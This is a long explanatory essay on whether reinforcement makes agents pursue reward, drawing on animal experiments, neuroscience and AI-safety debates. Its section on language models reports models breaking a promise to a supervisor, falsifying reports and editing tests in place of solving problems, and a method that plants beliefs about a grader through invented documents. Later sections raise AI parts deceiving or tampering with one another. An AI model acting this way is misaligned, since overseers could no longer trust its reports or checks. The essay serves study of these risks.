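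In the most ingenious experiment, forty students saw cards in pairs. To earn points, they had to choose the better card and guess its exact value. Some cards had a fixed value. Others were worth either 1 or 2 points, or either 3 or 4, and the experimenter picked one of the two values at random, so a student who knew the card would guess right about half the time. The "never-right" cards also had two possible values, but the experimenter always displayed the one the student hadn't guessed. Students could therefore learn that such a card was worth 3 or 4 points without ever receiving a point for choosing it.

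Afterwards Estes paired all the better cards with one another and recorded how often students chose each:

| Value of the card | Payment during training | Share of test choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every correct guess | 7% |
| 1 or 2 | About half the time | 25% |
| 1 or 2 | Never | 17% |
| 2 | Every correct guess | 41% |
| 3 | Every correct guess | 64% |
| 3 or 4 | About half the time | 74% |
| 3 or 4 | Never | 73% |
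| 4 | Every correct guess | 98% |

The students chose a card that had never earned them a reward about as often as a matching card that had. A policy-gradient learner could not do this, because every choice of such a card would have given it a reward of 0. Estes concluded that a reward affects behavior when the person recalls it while choosing, not when they receive it.

He admitted that his data couldn't rule out some direct strengthening. Seeing a 4 may be slightly pleasant even to a student who doesn't get the points, so the cards that earned no points may still have been slightly rewarding. The students were also adults who knew that they were supposed to collect points, which gave them a reason to plan, whereas a smoker reaching for a cigarette isn't trying to maximize a score. The experiment shows that people can choose by knowledge alone, but not that they always do.

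### What rats know without being rewarded

Rats don't follow instructions, but they too can know more than rewards have taught them. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time. Another group found none for six days, ate later in the home cage, and kept wandering into dead ends. On the seventh day these rats found food at the end, and by the next day their errors had dropped almost to the level of the group that had always had food. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik got the same result in a larger maze, with food introduced on the eleventh day. One meal could hardly have reinforced every correct turn, so the rats must have learned the layout earlier, when they had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

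Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) tested whether a rat working for food still has the food in mind. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind for free. The researchers then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused it. When the lever was returned, it no longer delivered pellets. The rats pressed it less if the illness had followed the pellets they used to work for. Pressing had never led to anything bad, so its stored value should still have been high. The rats must have known which pellet the lever produced and that they no longer wanted it. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing regardless, so an action that starts out planned can become a habit.

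Even the brain's dopamine signal, which many researchers interpret as a model-free prediction error, adjusts in this way. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) fed rats until they no longer wanted a food. The rats' dopamine response to a cue for that food fell quickly, although they had not experienced the cue with the food since they stopped wanting it.

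Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall just before a device squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After the rats had been through this at least 50 times, the researchers gave them injections that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the lever appeared without the salt water. The rats went straight to it, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds.

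Nothing in their past could have reinforced this. The salt had always tasted disgusting to them, and they hadn't tasted it since the injections. They showed no new interest in another lever that predicted nothing, so they weren't just agitated. After their salt levels recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, again without a new taste of the salt.

A critic that stores one value per lever would have given this lever a low value and needed several pleasant tastes to raise it. But the rats were not necessarily planning. The model in *Reward Bases* (2024) stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by the body's current needs. If the lever's salt value is 1, and the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1 when the body runs short of salt, the lever goes from repulsive to attractive without any learning. The weight on salt is presumably innate.

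Other experiments suggest that when rats have nothing innate to rely on, they must learn from experience how good a reward is in a given state. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains produce motivation and what this implies for AI, compares the salt rats with rats that Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained. While hungry, these rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, only those that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever. The others pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. They knew that the lever led to a drink, but not how good a drink is to a thirsty rat.

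Byrnes explains the contrast by timing. In his model of the brain, an innate circuit can respond to a predicted taste, but such predictions fade if the taste is more than a few seconds or a few steps away. The salt arrived as soon as the lever retracted, while a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk over and open a flap. In one study by Balleine, rats that had learned to press a lever when hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. Being full seems to have affected the last step and not the earlier one.

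Heroin is like the sugar water to someone who has never tried the drug. The person knows that the needle leads to the high, but hasn't learned from experience to value the high, and humans didn't evolve a circuit for wanting heroin when the body lacks it. This is why describing the drug doesn't cause a craving. The same reasoning can't account for smokers who obey a ban, since many of them have never paid the fine for breaking it. But most people have paid some fine or been embarrassed before, and they can value a new fine or embarrassment by analogy.

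### What a reinforced agent wants

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave much the same answer for artificial agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that a signal can do all the updating of an agent without becoming the agent's goal. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two things people expect of reward: that it provide the signals that update an agent, and that it be what the agent tries to achieve.

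His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends." Reward doesn't create thoughts about reward itself, such as "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry," and strengthens them only if the person was thinking them. People who do think this way may gradually come to care about reward for its own sake.

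Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot may eventually understand what the button does, but its training has strengthened habits of noticing and picking up trash, and none of these leads it to press the button. A robot that can foresee the result of pressing the button even has a reason not to, because it would turn itself into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is.

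Textbook theorems seem to contradict this, because they guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that if such theorems applied to people, everyone would become a drug addict. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a distant reward back through every situation that leads to it, so the agent would cross the world to take cocaine. But value iteration requires a complete list of the rewards in every situation, which no person has. Learning algorithms with similar guarantees have to try every action, and Turner says an agent that did this in the real world would soon kill itself.

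In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the lever-pressing learner above. The planner needs a separate argument, and Byrnes had already supplied one in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes a planning agent called DEDRA (desire-driven agent) and a little demon, representing the learning rule, that edits its desires. DEDRA's desires attach to concepts in its world model, such as candy, and it plans to get whatever it desires. If it gave an event 10 points of desire and the event brought a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever DEDRA was thinking about at the time. This is only a rule of thumb, because the demon doesn't understand the world.

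DEDRA can't look up the reward for something that hasn't happened, so it plans with its own estimates, which only experienced rewards can correct. This is why a planner that is told about heroin won't necessarily seek it. To make it do so, someone would have to set its reward estimate directly, as the message did for the planner at the levers.

DEDRA could still come to desire reward itself if it was thinking about reward when the demon made an edit. Byrnes thinks that other concepts will usually get there first, an effect he calls "Finders Keepers." Suppose a child has learned that candy brings a reward of 1, and gives it 1 point of desire. Years later, the child learns that the reward is a brain signal caused by candy. Candy already predicts the reward perfectly, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, the demon has nothing to correct, and the brain signal never becomes desirable. Byrnes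 therefore expects at most a weak wish for reward that competes with many other desires. He argues only that an agent won't necessarily want to seize its reward button, and allows that one might try.

This protection lasts only as long as the older concept predicts reward as well as the newer one. If the trainer sometimes rewards a robot for hiding trash under a rug, "the trainer thinks the trash is gone" predicts reward better than "the trash is gone." Reward prediction errors then reappear, and the learning algorithm may assign credit to the trainer's opinion. Real reward signals have many flaws like this, so the argument is much stronger for candy than for most tasks companies train AI on.

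### Objections from a moving reward

The writer gwern thinks Turner's claim fails even for model-free training. In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern compares two networks trained with the same policy-gradient algorithm to choose between two arms, only one of which gives a reward. A plain network without inputs learns to choose the left arm. If the reward moves to the right arm after training ends, the network keeps choosing left forever. The other network is recurrent, meaning it has a memory, and receives its past rewards as input. If the reward moved often enough during training, this network responds to a move after training by choosing the wrong arm perhaps five times and then abruptly switching, even though it is no longer being updated. If it also had an input indicating which arm is rewarded, it could learn to switch without first choosing the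 wrong one.

So a message about reward has no effect on a learner that stores only two numbers, but a richer network can learn through ordinary reinforcement to act on such messages. Gwern's example shows that a simple training algorithm doesn't necessarily produce a simple agent. It doesn't quite refute Turner, because choosing the rewarded arm is the whole task, so a network whose goal was to choose the right arm would behave identically to one whose goal was reward.

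In the same discussion, Seth Herd, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, argues that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. They add up a few vivid consequences and miss the rest, and he expects a more capable planner to pursue reward more strictly. One objection is that most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a maximally rewarding life. Herd answers that the grief of the family they would leave behind is vivid enough to outweigh the other consequences. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both entering the machine and refusing it predicts little. Turner concedes in a footnote that most people offered pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza would take the pleasure.

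### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

Unlike Turner's robot, language models learn from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement begins, and some of it is about rewards and graders. Reinforcement can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed this case, and he has since accepted that it weakens his argument.

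In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI present a way to test for reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Reward-seeking is normally invisible, because a model will write working code whether it is trying to please the grader or help the user.

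They change the model's belief and see whether its behavior follows. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that treat an invented fact as true, for example that OpenAI's grader favors single quotation marks in code. They then train the model to predict the text of these documents. The documents describe what the grader favors but never show a model acting on it, so there is no behavior to imitate. The procedure also involves no reward, so in Estes's terms the model gets only the information.

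A model that switches to single quotation marks after this might simply assume that users like them too. The researchers therefore pair the grader with an opponent. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants single quotation marks and users want double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate when users want them)

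A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version.

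They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either group against an invented EU law. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were just better at absorbing documents. The researchers also checked that explanation separately and found it inadequate. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

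A more serious test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that insisted on honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The models broke their promise at these rates:

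| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded task completion hardly changed its behavior, which suggests that it had been acting on that assumption. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. A similar difference appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

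Reinforcing a model for cheating seems to have the same effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding problems in a way that led them to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In a simple Python test, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

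These results favor gwern's side of the argument. The late snapshot changed its behavior after reading that honesty was rewarded, as the planner at the levers did, even though nobody then rewarded it for keeping its promise. The early snapshot received the same information but used it much less. Reinforcement between the two snapshots seems to have made the model more ready to act on its beliefs about reward.

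Whether the model values reward for its own sake is a separate question, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so the model never faced Turner's choice between reward and task completion in that test. The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming problems. Training on invented documents may also have altered the models in unmeasured ways.

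Newer models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during Claude Fable 5's training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

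## What happens when reward trains an agent's beliefs?

Højmark and colleagues gave a language model new beliefs without using reward, by training it to predict invented documents. A designer could instead let reward adjust an agent's beliefs along with its actions. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes imagines a deity who rebuilds a man's brain to learn this way. Whenever something very bad happens to the man, Ned, the learning rule traces the event back through all the connections in his brain and changes them to make a repeat less likely. While camping in the outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running toward him. Afterwards he finds camping less appealing, as the deity intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

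Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning improves brain regions that are basically behavioral but would worsen those that are basically epistemic (concerned with what is true). If a trip to Lion Country ends in a mauling, the brain should become less inclined to plan such trips. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so a visual cortex that learned from pleasure and pain would learn not to recognize lions, which would leave the person in danger of being eaten.

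### Learning to predict and learning to act

Abram Demski gave a more general reason to train beliefs separately in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), an essay he labeled "slightly crazy". To improve, a learner needs to know which way to change and by how much. Demski calls this information a gradient and argues that learners get it automatically for predictions but not for actions.

Suppose an agent sees a yellow blob in the grass and thinks there is a 10% probability that it's a lion. If it turns out to be a lion, the error is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the probability should have been higher. If it turns out to be dry grass, the error is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the probability should have been slightly lower. The observation supplies the right answer in both cases.

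Now suppose the agent runs away and receives a reward of −5. It can't tell whether running was a mistake, because it never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed. The −5 may also be the result of something it did an hour earlier. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing*, Byrnes compares reward to a teacher who writes only that an essay was bad, and a prediction error to one who adds that the paragraphs should be shorter. Estes's students learned about twice as fast when they also saw what the rejected response would have earned, which a learner that acts usually can't see.

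Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. The usual way to bridge it is to learn to predict first and then use the predictions to judge actions. A company whose profits fall can do little with the profit figure alone, but if it understands its sales and production, it can find the department at fault, or conclude that a recession is to blame and change nothing. In actor-critic learning, the actor similarly learns from the critic's predictions.

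Reward changes the critic only by giving it something to predict. If the designer instead trained the critic to make its own estimates as high as possible, it would rate everything highly and the actor would learn nothing. Demski therefore thinks that learners seem to need an "incorruptible" predictive part, which trains the acting part.

In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland designed programs made of many small rules that paid one another for useful work. A rule that produced a good result received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. The scheme was ruined by parasitic rules, which accumulated money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. A trained agent's belief could survive in the same way, because reward happens to follow it and not because it helps produce the reward.

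Demski found some ways to learn without a predictive part. Policy-gradient methods credit a reward to every action that came before it. Bad actions get some undeserved credit, but the errors average out if the agent meets the same situations often enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that compares its recent average reward with its lifetime average and undoes its latest changes if the recent average is worse. Demski compares this to getting amnesia after a rough period in life. If the agent's rewards decline steadily whatever it does, it undoes every change and never learns.

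Evolution doesn't need a predictive part either, because it selects genomes directly by their reproductive success. But an animal can't learn from that signal during its life, because its death is part of the signal. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in his response to *Reward Is Enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. He thinks reward is obviously enough to produce perception and language if it means reproductive success over many generations, but that the claim is false if it means the reward an animal receives in its lifetime, because brains also learn in other ways.

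The gradient gap makes a predictive part very useful, but it doesn't show that reward would corrupt one. Whether it would depends on what the reward is for and how far back training assigns credit.

### When it pays to miss the lion

Suppose that one yellow blob in ten is a lion. An animal's visual system reports either "lion," in which case the animal flees, or "grass," in which case it stays. The fright and the running cost 5 together. Staying is free unless the blob is a lion, and then the mauling costs 100. The average reward for each report depends on which consequences the training counts:

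| Chance of a lion | Consequences counted | Reward for "lion" | Reward for "grass" | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | −5 | −10 | "Lion" |
| 10% | Only the immediate fright and flight | −5 | 0 | "Grass" |
| 100% | All | −5 | −100 | "Lion" |
| 100% | Only the immediate fright and flight | −5 | 0 | "Grass" |

If all the consequences count, "lion" is the better report whenever the chance of a lion is above 5%, but if only the immediate ones count, "grass" is always better, even when a lion is certainly there. Discounting later consequences can also make "grass" the better report. With a discount factor of 0.9, "grass" is worth −5.3 on average if a mauling would come six steps after the report, which is still worse than the −5 for "lion". If the mauling would come seven steps after, "grass" is worth −4.8 and becomes the better report.

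Several readers made this objection to Alexander, who collected their replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One of them, Phil, pointed out that reinforcement learning maximizes total reward, and a ruined day is better than being eaten. KJZ, who works on machine learning, thought the deciding factor was how quickly the consequences arrive. Pain from an injured foot almost instantly changes how a person walks, but a bad political opinion may never hurt the person who holds it.

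Another commenter, Fox, argued that Alexander was making the wrong comparison. An agent should compare the actions available in its current situation. If there is a lion, running is better than not running, and failing to see the lion doesn't make it go away. Reinforcement-learning theory therefore favors accurate beliefs when the situation is partly hidden. Fox compared the mistake to that of an organization that punishes people who bring bad news because it can't yet tell them apart from the people who caused it.

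Alexander answered with an example that has no delayed consequences. He buys Bitcoin, plans to hold it until he retires, and checks the price every day. A green upward arrow makes him feel smart and rich, and a red downward arrow makes him feel dumb and poor. If a truck kills him at 64, before he sells, he is never punished for misreading an arrow. Alexander asked why, in that case, he doesn't start to hallucinate green arrows.

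If a green arrow feels like +1, a red one feels like −1, and the two are equally common, accurate vision earns an average of 0 a day, while seeing green every day earns 1. Giving more weight to future rewards doesn't favor accuracy, because seeing a red arrow as green causes no later loss. A visual system trained perfectly by reward would therefore learn to hallucinate. People don't, which is good evidence that these feelings don't train human vision, at least not at this level of detail. Alexander allowed that people might instead see accurately because any change large enough to turn a red arrow green would also spoil the rest of their sight. He added that people are bad at giving up brownies for their health but see lions as lions every time, so the same kind of learning probably isn't responsible for both.

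A learner therefore goes blind either because credit assignment stops before the real consequences arrive or because the reward depends on the belief itself. Both happened to Ned. The spider hadn't bitten him, so the learning rule acted only on the bad event of seeing it.

Even when reward reflects all the consequences, it doesn't exactly train the visual system to report the truth. In the example, "lion" is the best report for every blob, yet it is wrong nine times out of ten. If a sprained ankle lowers the reward for fleeing to −20, the best report changes to "grass," although the blobs look the same. The visual system would have to relearn its reports from new rewards. A system that reports a 10% chance of a lion doesn't have to change, because the acting part can compare −20 for fleeing with an expected −10 for staying, and choose to stay. This makes separate training worthwhile even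 where there is no danger of wishful thinking.

### Why a game score can train perception

Engineers have successfully trained perception on reward. A commenter on Byrnes's post about sensory processing gave the example of DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games. DeepMind used the same sort of network as AlexNet, which had learned to recognize objects from labeled photographs, but replaced the labels with a signal derived from the game score. Reward therefore shaped everything from the first visual features to the choice of move. This training worked just as well and didn't cause the program to hallucinate high scores.

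Byrnes replied that the score comes from outside the agent. If the Atari agent wrongly "sees" that it has won, the emulator still awards it no points. Wishful thinking requires both that the reward depend partly on the world model's output and that training change the world model to increase that reward.

In people, by contrast, reward can depend on beliefs. Most people would find it rewarding to open a report card and see an A+ in every subject. Byrnes thinks the brainstem calculates this reward, but the brainstem can't read English, so it has to rely on the cortex to interpret the card. If the reward then trained the same parts of the cortex to produce more reward, they would learn to read every grade as an A+.

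The commenter thought this changed nothing. They argued that a reward for getting an A+ would improve the brain's ability to read report cards, and that an internal reward close enough to the ideal one would work too. That is true when only a real A+ produces the reward. In Byrnes's example, misreading a C produces the same pleasure, so training strengthens the misreading. Later events, such as a rejection from a college, could correct it, but they would have to outweigh the pleasure that comes with every misreading.

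The Atari agent can also keep learning after it dies. If it deludes itself about where it is and falls into a snake pit, it starts another game with adjusted connections and better beliefs. An animal has only one life in which to learn, and the commenter granted that this is a real difference. Byrnes said he would be interested to see an agent learn entirely from reward, from a random start, in an unfamiliar world that could kill it permanently and gave no steady stream of reliable rewards.

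Reward can also train beliefs safely if it pays for accuracy. Carl Shulman suggested this in a comment on Byrnes's *Valence & Beliefs*, proposing AI systems whose main reward comes from doing well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. One common scoring rule pays

reward = −(p − y)²

where p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For blobs that are lions one time in ten, a forecast of 10% earns −0.09 on average. A forecast of 0 earns −0.10 and a forecast of 100% earns −0.90. No forecast does better than the true 10%, so wishing costs the forecaster reward. This works only if something other than the forecaster's own opinion decides whether there was a lion.

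### Separate teaching signals in the brain

Byrnes believes that evolution solved Ned's problem by training different parts of the brain differently. On his account, low-level vision and hearing learn only by prediction. The brainstem and hypothalamus calculate the main reward and learn almost nothing, since otherwise they could maximize a signal they produce themselves. The amygdala and some other regions that help assess situations have their own corrections, separate from the main reward.

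Birdsong shows why one reward may not be enough, even without any risk of wishful thinking. A young bird should be rewarded for singing well, so that it learns which sounds to make. But that reward would give a bad singer little reason to practice, though it needs practice the most. Rewarding improvement wouldn't solve this, because a bird that improved slowly would find practice dull and give up. The solution is to use two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the voice gets a reward for good singing, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets a reward for practicing while the song is still bad.

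In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes cites recordings from songbirds that fit this idea. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in one midbrain area connect to the system that controls singing, and these were the ones that signaled errors in the song. Most of the neurons connecting to other movement areas carried no information about singing. Byrnes has since added a warning that the article contains important errors, mostly about which brain structures do what, so his details need checking against other work.

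*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of his claim about vision. The researchers had mice run through two virtual corridors whose walls showed different natural textures, such as leaves or circles. Some mice received water in one of the corridors and learned to lick there in anticipation. Others ran through the same corridors without receiving any. The researchers recorded from as many as 90,000 neurons at once and found that, after training, many more neurons in certain visual areas responded differently to the two textures. Most of these changes also appeared in the mice that had received no water.

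The unrewarded learning also helped once rewards were introduced. In a second experiment, mice that had spent ten days running through the two textured corridors without reward could tell them apart on the first day they had to lick for water. Mice without this experience, or with experience of plain gratings instead, could not, though they caught up within five days. Like the rats that wandered through a maze before anyone put food in it, these mice had learned about their surroundings before any reward depended on it.

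Reward did affect the visual system in one way. In the rewarded mice only, neurons toward the front of the visual areas became active when the animal expected water and went quiet when it arrived. Schultz (2016) also describes neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process input from the eyes, that respond to an image and then, slightly later, to its value. Byrnes attributed a similar result in macaques to attention, because the neurons most affected by reward were also the ones most affected by attention. He compared it to a person who loves finding pennies and therefore looks harder at a penny than at a nickel. His explanation is plausible, but even if it is wrong, a visual neuron can carry information about reward without the animal having learned to see whatever is pleasant.

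None of the textures was frightening, so the mice don't show what happens when an image predicts harm. Animals more often seem to become better at detecting whatever comes before pain, the opposite of what we'd expect if pain trained their perception as it trained Ned's. *Associative learning shapes visual discrimination in a web-based classical conditioning task* lists studies in which a tone or smell that predicted harm came to produce a stronger response in the brain. People also learned to distinguish smells that they couldn't tell apart before one of them predicted something unpleasant. In *Aversive learning shapes neuronal orientation tuning in human visual cortex* (McTeague, 2015), 15 people saw striped patterns at various angles and heard a nasty noise with the one at 45 degrees. Their visual response to that angle grew, while their responses to 35 and 55 degrees shrank, which should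 make the 45-degree pattern stand out.

At least one experiment suggests the opposite. In *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes* (2021), pairing an image with something unpleasant strongly reduced the primary visual cortex's response to the image. The animals may still have noticed the image, but a weaker response is what a Ned-like brain would show, and the other studies give no reason to dismiss it.

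### A reward for noticing threats

Byrnes originally argued that reward trains no sensory processing at all. He limited the claim to low-level processing after a reader told him about the inferotemporal cortex, a region that recognizes objects but is connected to the brain's reward-learning circuits. He thinks this region helps choose what to look at and gets its own reward for finding anything important. Spotting a lion nearly hidden in the grass would be bad news for the planning part of the brain, but the inferotemporal cortex would receive a burst of dopamine for finding it.

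This region sends signals to the tail of the striatum, which has an unusual dopamine supply. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, review experiments on the tail in mice. Dopamine there rose when the mice felt a puff of air or heard a loud sound, but hardly responded to water. When researchers stimulated the tail's dopamine fibers as a mouse drank, the mouse avoided the side where it had received the stimulation. Stimulation in the ventral striatum, an area known for reward signals, attracted the mouse instead. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail no longer learned to avoid air puffs, although they still learned to avoid a bitter taste or a smaller drink.

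The signal behaves like a prediction error for danger. In *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) played mice a tone and then gave them a mild shock. At first, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose at the shock. As the mice learned that the tone predicted the shock, the response to the shock shrank and a response to the tone appeared, just as the critic's error moved from the food to the passage in the rat's first trips. Mice that had lost the neurons that release this dopamine learned less fear of the tone, but they could still learn that a cue predicted a reward.

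*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) found a different dopamine signal in the same area, the tail of the striatum. Mice heard sounds and had to move left or right for a reward. Dopamine in this area rose when the mice moved, and rose less as each movement became a more predictable response to its sound. The rise didn't depend on the size of the reward, and stimulating dopamine release there made the mice repeat whatever they had just done after that sound. Perhaps different neurons in the area carry different signals, or the same neurons serve different functions in different tasks. Both findings support Byrnes's general view, because neither signal is the main reward. But neither finding shows that the inferotemporal cortex gets a reward for spotting lions, so that idea is still a guess.

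Dopamine alone doesn't show whether a part of the brain is learning to get rewards. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral cue followed which. Dopamine tracked errors in these predictions as well as errors in predicting reward, in the same two areas. The brain is evidently not divided as neatly as Byrnes proposes. His argument still holds, because an error about a neutral cue moves the rat's prediction toward what happened, not toward what the rat would like.

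### What is worth predicting

The world contains far more than any agent can predict, so an agent whose predictive part had no information about reward would waste most of its effort, for example by studying every blade of grass as carefully as it studied lions. Demski raised this objection to his own proposal. Practical concerns should decide what an agent predicts and how much computation it uses, but they may corrupt the predictive part once they enter it.

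Experts do learn to see what matters to them. A commenter on Byrnes's post described nurses who could tell when a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection, sometimes before the tests did. The nurses called it intuition, but when a researcher asked about particular cases, they could recall which small signs had caught their attention. Almost half of the signs they listed weren't in the medical literature. For example, adults with infections become irritable, but a very premature baby may stop crying when someone picks it up.

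Byrnes suggested that reward influences this learning indirectly. It trains the nurse to pay attention to the baby, and attention makes her visual system learn faster there, but what it learns still depends on what she sees. Gabriel, another commenter on Alexander's essay, had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments and proposed a similar idea: "The brain trains on magnitude and acts on sign." On Gabriel's view, the size of a reward or punishment determines how much the brain learns from it, and whether it was good or bad matters only when the brain chooses an action. People remember terrible events vividly, whereas a brain that simply learned to avoid unpleasant thoughts would forget them.

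This can be safe, but it depends on when the agent decides to learn faster. Let the agent update its estimate of the chance of a lion by

new p = p + α(y − p)

where α is the learning rate and y is 1 for a lion and 0 for grass. If α is higher for yellow blobs than for clouds, the agent learns about blobs sooner, and its estimate still settles around the true 10%. Suppose instead that α depends on what the blob turned out to be, with 0.5 for a terrifying lion and 0.05 for boring grass. The upward and downward corrections then balance when

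0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.05 × p

which gives a p of about 53%. The agent ends up believing that half of all blobs are lions. It learned only from what it saw, but it learned ten times as much from the lions. This is wishful thinking in reverse, and the same rule would make an agent too optimistic if pleasant surprises were the memorable ones.

Demski's worry about corruption is therefore justified, though it has a partial remedy. An agent can use practical concerns to decide how closely to study a blob, provided it does so before it knows what the blob is. Brains may not follow this rule. Byrnes thinks the brain chemical acetylcholine raises the learning rate after both rewards and punishments, and if he is right, people should overestimate how often memorable things happen.

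### Can an agent live with two aims?

Demski's other objection is that a divided agent looks unstable. One part pursues what the agent wants, and the other pursues accuracy. He says that these are really two agents, and compares them to two kings on one chessboard. If the acting part became powerful enough to redesign the whole system, it might remove the predictive part's protection and so destroy what made the agent competent.

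Byrnes answered that an agent can approve of having parts whose aims differ from its own. He would enjoy owning a copy of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, even though world peace isn't one of its aims. Similarly, if he could edit his brain, he wouldn't make his visual system pursue the same reward as his plans, because he wants to know what is really in front of him.

The lion example supports him. An agent choosing between a visual system that reports the blob and one that ignores it faces the same payoffs as before, −5 against −10, so it should keep the accurate one. But the Bitcoin example doesn't support him, because an agent that cares only about how it feels when it looks at the arrow would gain by rewiring its eyes to see green. The division is stable when the agent needs accurate beliefs to get what it wants in the world, but not when it wants a feeling that a false belief could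 supply.

Byrnes also admitted that parts with different aims can conflict. He knows a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem reacts as if it weren't, so he turns back and misses the rest of the walk. AlphaZero is harmless partly because it can only play chess. If it were a powerful agent with its own goals, he would want it to share his goals. In an AI system with several separately trained parts, one part might learn to deceive another or tamper with it.

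Byrnes expects the danger to be greatest in the middle of training. At the start, the planning part is too weak to interfere with the others. By the end, if all goes well, it understands why its designers built it that way and approves. In between, it may be capable enough to undermine the other parts but have no reason yet to leave them alone. Byrnes calls this period "The Fraught Valley". He proposes to delay its start by making the other parts harder to corrupt, and to end it sooner by giving the planning part good motives early. He makes a similar case for training what an AI tells people separately from what it plans.

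The planner can also mislead the rest of the agent without tampering, by avoiding information. Replying to Alexander, Byrnes said that the main reward probably has little influence on whether a person looks at a lion, but that it does drive the decision to open an email. A person who never opens the email won't learn what it says, even if their visual system is accurate.

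## How does wishful thinking enter through the choice of what to think about?

An agent can mislead itself even if its world model learns without bias, because the agent chooses what the model learns from. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes notes that people don't spend the day opening an empty wallet, expecting each time to find it full of cash. The world model learns by predicting what the senses will register next, so one look inside the wallet corrects it, however much the person wants the money. But the person also decides where to look, what to read and whom to talk to, and reward trains those decisions.

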